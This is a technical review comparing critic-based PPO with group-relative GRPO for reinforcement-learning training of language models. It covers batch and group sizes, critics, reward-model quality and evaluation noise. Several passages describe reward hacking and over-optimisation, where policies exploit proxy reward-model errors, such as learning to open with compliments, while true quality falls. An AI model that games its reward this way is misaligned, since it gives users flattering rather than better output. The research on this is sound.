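A budget of about 1.05 million replies, with 32 prompts per update, allows 4,096 updates with groups of 8, 512 with groups of 64, and only 64 with groups of 512. Cheng and colleagues tested such trade-offs between group size and number of updates on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. Models trained with small groups improved quickly but levelled off early, while those trained with large groups kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. In one series, groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512.

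Large groups helped on easy problems by making the model more reliable at what it could already solve, and on hard problems by including rare correct answers. If the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of 16 replies has a 15 per cent chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 99 per cent chance.

All these experiments used GRPO-type methods, so they do not show whether a critic would have done better. They do show that 16 replies per prompt is not an equally good setting for GRPO at every compute budget. A researcher who extends both runs without increasing the group size may underestimate what GRPO could achieve by a growing amount.

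Critic-based methods can spread their replies over more prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show why this can help. For a batch of $B$ replies with $G$ replies per prompt and a fixed baseline for each prompt, the variance of the gradient is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_B)=\frac{V_{\text{within}}+G\,V_{\text{between}}}{B}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the gradient varies between replies to the same prompt, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. Sampling more replies per prompt averages out only the variation within prompts. If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 15 and $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1, for example, 1,024 prompts with one reply each give a total variance of 16/1,024, while 64 prompts with 16 replies each give 31/1,024, almost twice as much.

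Choi and colleagues compared allocations of one and eight replies per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, calculating the baselines from separate replies so that they were equally good for both. Eight replies per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one, and the difference was larger when the prompts covered several subjects. This supports the suspicion that BPCO gained partly from training on more prompts, not only from giving each token its own credit.

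But the effect on mathematics training may be small. Li and colleagues found that GRPO learned at about the same rate from 128 prompts with 8 replies each as from 64 prompts with 16 each. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also found little difference between 8, 16, 24 and 32 replies per prompt when the total batch stayed the same. Both studies tested a much narrower range than Cheng and colleagues did, and neither tested a single reply per prompt, where PPO differs most from GRPO.

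### Larger batches on the same hardware

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, separate the speed of learning into two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\frac{dJ}{dN}\times\frac{dN}{dt}$$

Here $J$ is the model's score, $N$ is the number of replies it has trained on and $t$ is elapsed time. The first factor is how much the model learns from each reply, and the second is how quickly the system generates and uses replies. A larger batch saves time only if it speeds up the system by more than it reduces learning per reply.

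They measured both factors by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the same hardware, with eight replies per prompt. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, except in the last row below. The target was about 77 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Prompts per update | Updates to target | Replies to target | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
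| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Li and colleagues ran the same algorithm with batches of 128 and 1,024 prompts. The larger batch was eight times as efficient per update, about equally efficient per reply, and 29 per cent faster in hours. A comparison between PPO and GRPO that matched only updates could therefore easily make a larger batch look like a better method. The reply counts are approximate because they tested the model only at intervals.

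The PPO runs used a different model, so the results do not compare the two methods directly. But they show that a critic may reduce collection time by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of replies. Quadrupling PPO's batch from 256 to 1,024 replies raised collection time only from 39 to 68 seconds. If a critic let a developer use a quarter as many replies, collection time on the same hardware would therefore fall by about 43 per cent, not 75. The developer could recover more of the saving by using fewer GPUs.

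The issue in the last row of the table may also affect Wei and colleagues' experiment. They list one policy learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for mathematics batches of 4 to 4,096 replies. PPO and GRPO shared that rate, so it did not obviously favour either, but models trained with the largest batches probably learned less from each reply than they could have. Retuning the rate might change the batch size at which GRPO caught up.

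### Early speed and final level

The result of a comparison also depends on when it ends. Khatri and colleagues describe training with a curve that rises from a starting score $R_0$ towards a final level $R_\infty$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^q}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $q$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a low $C_{\text{mid}}$ can improve quickly but still reach only a low final level.

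For example, suppose two methods start at 20 per cent and have $q=1$. Method X has a final level of 55 per cent and gets halfway there in 500 GPU-hours. Method Y has a final level of 65 per cent but takes 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37.5 | 29.0 |
| 2,000 | 48.0 | 42.5 |
| 4,750 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| 16,000 | 53.9 | 60.0 |

X would lead by 5.5 points in a test at 2,000 GPU-hours, and Y would lead by 6.1 points in a test at 16,000. Both results would be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would not know that the lead switches as compute increases.

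Khatri and colleagues found such reversals in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Runs with larger batches or a higher limit on reply length learned more slowly at first but reached a higher final level. The curves also predicted later results well. For the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the model's progress up to 100,000.

None of the training methods they compared has a critic, so the results do not rank PPO against GRPO. They also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, because early progress did not reliably follow the curve. Many comparisons of PPO and GRPO use fewer GPU-hours than that. For instance, some of Wei and colleagues' terminal runs took fewer than 350, although on different GPUs and with a smaller model.

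The ranking of PPO and GRPO could reverse during training as PPO's critic warms up. It could also reverse if GRPO collapses late in training, as it did in Search-R1, or if one method overfits, as BPCO did with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99.

A learning curve shows how a method's performance changes during training and whether it was still improving when the run ended. If one curve has levelled off and the other is still rising, their order at the last checkpoint may change with more training. A curve plotted against GPU-hours is more useful than one plotted against updates because it includes the compute used by the critic.

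### Smaller critics

A critic can be smaller than the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) first used a single 0.6-billion-parameter critic to guide an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy improved, but less than with a full-size critic.

Adding a second small critic and averaging the two predictions helped little at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same replies, so they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then divided the replies to each prompt between the critics, so that both saw every prompt but learned from different replies. Averaging their predictions then helped more.

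The largest test paired a 14-billion-parameter policy with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each. By the operation count above, this setup takes about 1.12 times as much arithmetic as GRPO, while a full-size critic takes 1.8 times as much. Liu and colleagues measured 20 per cent less peak memory than standard PPO and about 20 seconds less per training step, which brought both memory use and step time close to GRPO's.

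They also report higher accuracy than standard PPO, by more than 6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3 per cent for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones. Better value estimates may not account for all of this gain. The method also skips policy updates on tokens where the two critics agree closely, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. In a test that reused each batch several times, skipping the 20 per cent of tokens with the closest agreement added about 6 points by itself. The savings in compute are therefore easier to attribute to the smaller critics than the gains in accuracy are.

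### Values from the policy's internal states

POISE, a method by Choi and colleagues, removes the separate critic but keeps a learned baseline. A small linear model, called a probe, predicts the expected reward for the prompt from the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Its inputs are averages of these states near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the policy's uncertainty about each token. The policy has already computed the states, so the probe adds almost no computation.

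To keep the gradient unbiased, POISE samples two replies to each prompt and predicts each reply's baseline from the other's hidden states. The full method averaged 50.1 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent for a version that used each reply's own hidden states.

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues gave all methods the same compute budget and trained them on problems from six subjects, including mathematics, code and science. The table shows average scores on 17 benchmarks.

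| Method | Replies per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The comparison with RLOO is more informative because both methods sampled two replies per prompt. POISE led by 1.7 and 1.6 points, which suggests that a learned prediction makes a better baseline than the reward of one other reply. RLOO roughly matched DAPO while sampling a quarter as many replies per prompt. That fits the variance formula, although DAPO differs from RLOO in other ways.

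POISE also scored slightly higher than PPO with a full-size critic on the mathematics benchmarks, at 50.1 per cent to 49.3. POISE gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so it cannot have gained from separating good steps from bad ones. The result suggests that much of a critic's benefit as a baseline may be available with very little compute. The experiment did not include long agent tasks, where credit for individual steps could matter more.

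### Training without waiting for a group

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate replies while others update the policy. A critic adds little elapsed time if the training GPUs would otherwise be idle. But GRPO can't calculate an advantage until every reply in a group is finished. If 5 per cent of replies are very slow, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one slow reply. While the finished replies in those groups wait, the policy moves further from the version that generated them.

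Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the wait by sampling one reply per prompt and taking the baseline from a critic. Their method, SAO, can use each reply as soon as it is finished. It updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers because they had made the critic's training unstable.

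The comparison of SAO with GRPO used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both methods used 128 replies per batch, which for GRPO meant eight replies to each of 16 prompts. Both ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the policy generated them. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks and one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
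|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0 | 29.8 |

SAO led on all five by 2.8 to 4.3 points. The methods performed similarly until about 400 training steps, so a shorter experiment would probably have shown little difference between them.

Using one reply per prompt was not enough by itself. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards for the same prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 79.8 per cent. The critic's training also mattered. Without the frozen layers, SAO scored below GRPO on AIME 2025, at 90.6 per cent, but still above it on BeyondAIME, at 74.5 per cent.

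The comparison matched the number of replies but not total compute. SAO used eight times as many prompts per batch and trained a critic, which GRPO did not need. SAO's second critic update adds up to six more operations per token and parameter to the earlier count. Avoiding the wait for slow replies could save enough time to make up for some or all of this extra computation, but Hou and colleagues compare accuracy by training step and do not report GPU-hours. A newer paper on single-reply training, *Li²SAO* (2026), gives every method the same number of accelerators and the same asynchronous system in its coding experiments. Plotting accuracy against elapsed time on this fixed hardware would show whether the time saved makes up for the time spent on the critic.

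## Whether the reward model decides the result

A comparison scored by a learned reward model can mislead even when the methods get equal tuning and compute. The method that raises the score faster may be training the policy to write better replies, or only to exploit the reward model's errors sooner, in which case it produces the worse language model despite being better at raising the score.

### How over-optimisation can reverse a ranking

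The standard demonstration comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having human raters score every reply would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies with the gold model, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's score, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

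The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The value of $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, so $\beta$ captured most of the difference between good and bad proxies. A larger $\beta$ means an earlier and lower peak.

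This curve can make two equally good methods look very different. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly. In an invented example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, two methods follow the same curve, but $d$ grows by 0.06 per step with the fast method and by 0.03 with the slow one.

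| Training steps | Gold score, fast method | Gold score, slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 1.70 |

The fast method is ahead at 50 steps, barely ahead at 100 and far behind at 200, although both methods reach the same peak of 1.79. The proxy score would probably favour the fast method throughout.

Later work confirms the basic effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their formula fitted the results closely. They optimised by picking the best of several replies or by shifting probability directly towards high-scoring ones, so they did not compare PPO with GRPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train no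 separate reward model.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report an extreme example with PPO. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts with rated replies, using a reward model that picked the better of two replies about 70 per cent of the time. After one pass through the data, the trained model won only 0.1 per cent of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons with the model it had started from, even though its proxy reward kept increasing. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the learned reward also kept rising while the ground-truth score fell under RLOO, a group-relative method.

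### Equal distance and an independent judge

One remedy is to compare methods at equal distance from the reference model. In the invented example, the two methods would tie at every value of $d$, because they differ only in speed. Researchers need to measure the divergence of each checkpoint and plot quality against it. Using the same KL coefficient does not ensure equal distance, because GRPO's scaling of advantages changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

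Distance is an imperfect measure, though. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It gained much more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, so they warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward. If small groups give GRPO a noisy gradient, some of its divergence may be such drift, which would put GRPO at a disadvantage in a comparison at equal distance.

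PPO and GRPO both train by many small gradient steps, so the problem is probably milder between them than between PPO and best-of-$n$. A second plot, of gold score against proxy score, provides a check. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike on it. For PPO and GRPO, it would show how much real quality each method gains for the same rise in proxy score, which both maximise.

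Both plots need a measure of quality that is independent of the training reward. A language model can serve as the judge, but *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) notes that such judges are known to favour replies from their own model family, longer replies, and whichever reply they see first. Fu and colleagues showed each pair of replies to their judge, GPT-5-nano, in both orders, and two of them rated 200 pairs by hand. These two raters agreed with the judge on about 75 per cent of pairs and with each other on 78 per cent. All 200 pairs came from one PPO experiment, so the check does not establish that the judge would treat PPO and GRPO equally.

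### Noise from the standard deviation

Even when quality is measured fairly, errors in the reward model can affect one method more than another. GRPO is sensitive to small errors because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a reward model gives four replies scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, their GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 produce the same advantages. The differences in the first group may be noise, but GRPO gives them the same weight as the clear differences in the second. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the best reply has an advantage of 0.01 in the first group and 2 in the second.

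A verifier limits this problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation can weight one group of right and wrong answers at most 1.51 times as heavily as another. Graded scores have no such limit. If seven replies get the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth's advantage is 2.47, the same as for a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones.

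Suppose every score contains random noise with a variance of 0.25. The replies in one group vary a lot in true quality, while those in another are nearly equal.

| | Clear differences | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share of score variance that is real | 80% | 4% |
| Typical size of a GRPO advantage | 1 | 1 |
| Typical size of a Dr. GRPO advantage | 1.12 | 0.51 |

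GRPO gives near-ties the same weight as clear differences, although almost everything in the near-ties is noise. Dr. GRPO gives them a bit less than half the weight of the clear differences. Dropping the division by the standard deviation therefore avoids enlarging the noise but does not remove it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

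Training experiments partly support the argument. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard when the reward came from a model trained on preferences, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster learning without the division when another language model graded the replies. However, it measures learning by the training reward, which over-optimisation can also raise.

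Removing the division can also hurt results. *GDPO* (2026) describes training on tool use with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76 per cent of the time, while GRPO without the division never did. Removing it also lowered average accuracy slightly, from 30.2 to 29.3 per cent. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) covers the case where a reply's reward depends on the other replies in its group. There, keeping the division made no clear difference with groups of two and gave slightly worse results with groups of four.

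These experiments compare versions of GRPO with one another, not with PPO. Like Hu's results, they suggest that a noisy reward model can put standard GRPO at a disadvantage, but the weakness comes from GRPO's formula, not from group-relative methods in general.

### What a critic may take from the reward model

In critic-based methods, developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as Fu and colleagues did. The copy may inherit the reward model's errors, but that doesn't necessarily make it a bad critic, because its task is to predict the score the reward model will give, even when that score is wrong.

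An accurate critic could help the policy find the reward model's errors sooner. Suppose the reward model adds a point to any reply that opens with a compliment. A critic copied from it may raise its prediction by a point as soon as the compliment appears. At a low $\lambda$, the compliment then gets credit directly, without noise from the rest of the reply. A group-relative method would also learn to compliment the user, but only by comparing the scores of whole replies. This effect is hypothetical. A direct test would start one critic from the reward model and another from the policy, keep everything else the same, and compare the quality of the resulting policies at equal reward, judged independently of the reward model.

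A critic also learns from many prompts at once, so it may average out random errors in individual scores. If the scores for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, a perfect baseline leaves advantages with variance $\sigma^2$, while RLOO's advantages have variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{G-1}\right)$$

The perfect baseline therefore removes a share $1/G$ of RLOO's variance, which is 25 per cent with groups of four but only 6 per cent with groups of 16. At $\lambda=1$, a critic cannot reduce the variance further, because the noise in the reply's own score remains. Bootstrapping can reduce that noise but may introduce bias.

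Averaging across prompts can also hide real differences between them. If the average score is 0 for one prompt and 4 for another, a critic that predicts 2 for both makes every advantage 2 points too low on the first prompt and 2 points too high on the second. A group mean avoids this error because it is calculated separately for each prompt.

There is little direct evidence on these effects. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 to write less biased text, using a small learned reward model for both PPO and GRPO. GRPO did better on every benchmark. PPO's critic hardly improved (its loss fell from 0.251 to 0.213), which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the subjective, variable rewards.

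They also report that the standard deviation of the reward averaged 0.143 during PPO training and 0.067 during GRPO training. They take the lower figure as a sign of GRPO's stability, but it could mean that the GRPO model's replies had become more alike. They used a single reward model and gave PPO and GRPO the same learning rate, so the critic may have failed because of its settings rather than noise in the rewards.

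### Changing the reward model under a fixed algorithm

Several studies keep the algorithm the same and change the reward model. They mainly find that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how good a policy trained with it will be.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of the ground truth that ranked all replies correctly but gave them very similar scores. The table shows some of these reward models. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

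| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, half and half | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, trained only on UltraFeedback replies | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

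Reward variance here means how widely the scores spread across the replies that the policy is likely to write to the same prompt. It predicted progress better than accuracy did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The compressed model was perfectly accurate but produced slower progress than less accurate proxies. These correlations rest on only six reward models, the five proxies and the compressed one. The compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to make their point, strongly influences them.

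The theory behind the result gives a minimum training time that scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles that minimum. The reward model's accuracy matters more in longer runs. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on some proxy rewards raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With enough training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

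GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges updates on prompts with low reward variance. This should help if the small differences in reward are real and hurt if they are noise, so the quality of the reward model could change how GRPO ranks against methods that skip this step. Razin and colleagues say that their conclusions apply to GRPO as well as RLOO, but they did not test PPO.

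The best evidence for PPO comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the RewardBench test. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies. A reward model's benchmark score predicted the quality of its picks well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO.

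Benchmark scores were much less informative about PPO. They helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages on nine tasks close to DPO's 60.3. The starting model averaged 54.1. Malik and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who also found similar PPO results with reward models of differing accuracy.

The exception was a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, even if it had a top benchmark score. They also dropped sharply when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Razin and colleagues also found that the best of four public reward models varied with the policy. A PPO-versus-GRPO result with one reward model may therefore hold only for that reward model and policy. NVIDIA's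 reward model did very well on the original RewardBench, but that alone doesn't show that it suited the policy in either the PPO or the RLOO run.

### No experiment crosses reward quality with PPO and GRPO

To find out whether the reward model decides how PPO and GRPO rank, researchers would have to train both with several reward models of known and differing quality. A search found no such experiment, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes the interaction between reward noise and group-based training as underexplored.

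Reward model quality affects the comparison if it changes PPO's lead over GRPO. If PPO trailed GRPO by 2 points with an accurate reward model and led by 5 with a poor one, reward model quality would have shifted the comparison by 7 points in PPO's favor. A study has to vary both the algorithm and the reward model to measure this shift.

Fu and colleagues come closest. They compared raw reward-model scores with a bounded version, called Preference as Reward (PAR), under PPO, GRPO and a simpler critic-based method, A2C. PAR takes the score $r$ of a reply and the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reply from the reference model, and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1:

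$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

When PPO trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 on Anthropic's HH data with raw reward scores, the model's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps. PPO with Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. Both runs stayed stable with PAR. PPO with Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without PAR, so the starting model mattered too. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which supports the view that very large scores harm training partly by destabilising the critic.

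However, PAR changes the scale of the scores but not how they rank replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. GRPO was already less sensitive to scale because it divides by the standard deviation. The PPO runs also used $\lambda=0.95$, which makes the policy depend heavily on the critic. The experiment suggests that badly scaled rewards favour GRPO over PPO, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward model ranks replies badly.

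### A recent preference-training comparison

Some newer preference-training experiments do not include a critic. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced DPPO, the actor objective used in the BPCO experiments, in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with GRPO by training Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback prompts and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HH prompts, with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the learned reward model. DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO in both cases.

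Qi and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The appendix with these results lists UltraFeedback, not HH, as the training data. Both win rates are in per cent.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

These scores come from step 150. By step 450, DPPO's learned reward had risen from 51.3 to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They appear to have used AlpacaEval both to choose the checkpoint and to report the result, which may inflate the scores. GRPO's reward was only 36.7 at step 150 and 45.2 at step 450, so the two models in the table had reached different levels of reward. A plot of AlpacaEval scores against KL divergence would show whether DPPO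 produces better replies or just reaches the best score sooner.

The experiment does not include a critic-based method. Qi and colleagues use "PPO" to mean the clipping rule, regardless of how the advantages are calculated, so GRPO is a form of PPO by their definition. Their claim that DPPO improves on PPO is therefore about how to limit policy updates and is not evidence on whether a critic helps.

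The reward model in this experiment started from Llama, while the policies were Gemma and Qwen models. Malik and colleagues saw large drops with such mismatches under PPO, but here GRPO still gained 17.7 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval score. Group-relative methods might work better than PPO with a mismatched reward model, but the two studies used different models, and AlpacaEval measures something different from Malik and colleagues' nine tasks. Running PPO and GRPO with the same mismatched reward model would test this directly.

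### From verifiers to learned rewards

Most of the evidence in favour of critics comes from training with verifiers, and it might not carry over to preference training for several reasons. One is that group-relative methods waste fewer prompts with a reward model. On very easy or very hard problems, a verifier often gives every reply in a group the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient. A reward model rarely gives two different replies the same score, so nearly every group contributes, though some contribute mostly noise.

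Some improvements to critics also depend on the kind of reward. BPCO bounds the critic's predictions, so it requires a known lowest and highest reward. A reward model's scores have no natural limits, so a developer would first have to impose some, as PAR does. Replies in preference training are also usually much shorter than long mathematical solutions, so a critic has less opportunity to help by separating good steps from bad ones.

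Wei and colleagues' account of batch size still holds mathematically with a reward model, because a larger batch still brings GRPO's gradient closer to the true gradient of the reward. With a correct verifier, following that gradient leads towards more correct answers, but with a reward model it leads towards higher scores, including scores gained by exploiting the model's errors. A more accurate gradient can therefore bring over-optimisation sooner, whether the accuracy comes from a larger batch or a better critic.

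The source of the reward doesn't affect how $\lambda$ divides weight between the reward and the critic, or how much memory a critic needs, but it probably affects the size of a critic's lead. The rubric experiment in which BPCO finished about level with Dr. GRPO partly links the two settings, but its result is a reward curve, so it doesn't show which model an independent judge would have preferred.

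## Whether the measured differences exceed the noise

Many published differences between critic-based and group-relative methods are only one to five points, and chance alone can produce gaps of that size. Chance affects a comparison in four ways. A model samples its answers, so its score varies each time the test is run. The test itself is only a small sample of the possible problems. The training seed affects the order of the prompts and the replies that the policy samples, so a repeat run with a new seed produces a different model. Scores also rise and fall during training, so the result depends on which checkpoint the researchers report.

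### The error in an AIME score

Suppose a model answers each of AIME's 30 problems once and gets half of them right. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.091$$

or about 9 points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from 32 to 68 per cent.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving problem $i$, and it gives $k$ answers to each of $N$ problems, then

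$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{N}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{Nk}$$

The $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ term comes from the choice of problems, and the other term comes from the sampled answers. Only the sampling term shrinks as $k$ grows. Wang found that the Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution describes the spread of success rates across problems well. Under this distribution, the two terms contribute equally to the variance at 50 per cent accuracy.

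| Answers per problem | Error from sampled answers | Error from choice of problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 32 (avg@32) | 1.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

Averaging accuracy over 32 answers to each problem (avg@32) makes the sampling error small, but the combined error is still 6.6 points because it includes the error from the choice of problems. That choice would not matter to someone interested only in these 30 problems, but researchers usually treat AIME as a measure of general mathematical ability. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives results for AIME papers from 1983 to 2025, and accuracy varied widely from year to year.

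Repeated tests of the same model show the sampling error. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three tests of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, with eight answers per problem, and the scores were 42.9, 43.8 and 47.5 per cent.

### Comparing methods problem by problem

Two models usually find the same problems hard. If the test happens to contain many hard problems, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. The variance of the difference on a randomly chosen problem is

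$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two models' results on that problem. Comparing them problem by problem takes advantage of the covariance, while comparing two overall averages ignores it. The next table gives the standard error of the difference on AIME, in points, for two models with about 50 per cent accuracy. It assumes a correlation of 0.9 between their success rates on individual problems.

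| | One answer per problem | 32 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing overall averages | 12.9 | 9.3 |
| Comparing problem by problem | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Pairing helps most when researchers also sample many answers to each problem and average the scores. Even then, a difference of less than about 6.5 points on a single AIME paper could easily be chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

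VAPO's 10.4-point lead over DAPO on AIME 2024 is barely more than one standard error if one compares the averages, but it would be about three in a paired comparison with the correlation assumed here. Readers cannot check this from the published averages because the calculation needs results for each problem.

### Differences caused by the test setup

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. In their later AIME 2024 results, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points, close to the 6.5 in the calculation above. They recommend at least ten runs for small tests.

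The setup also affected scores. Changing the sampling temperature moved them by up to 15 points, and running the same model on five computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Some of that spread is probably sampling error, since the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by about 4 points by chance. Switching between two evaluation programs didn't change one model's score of 26.6 per cent but lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7.

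Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same setup. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 29.7 per cent on AIME 2024, and its starting model scored 28.7. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 30.3 on AIME 2025, where the starting model scored 22.3. Several other models improved much more on the 2024 test than on the 2025 one, which suggests overfitting to the older test.

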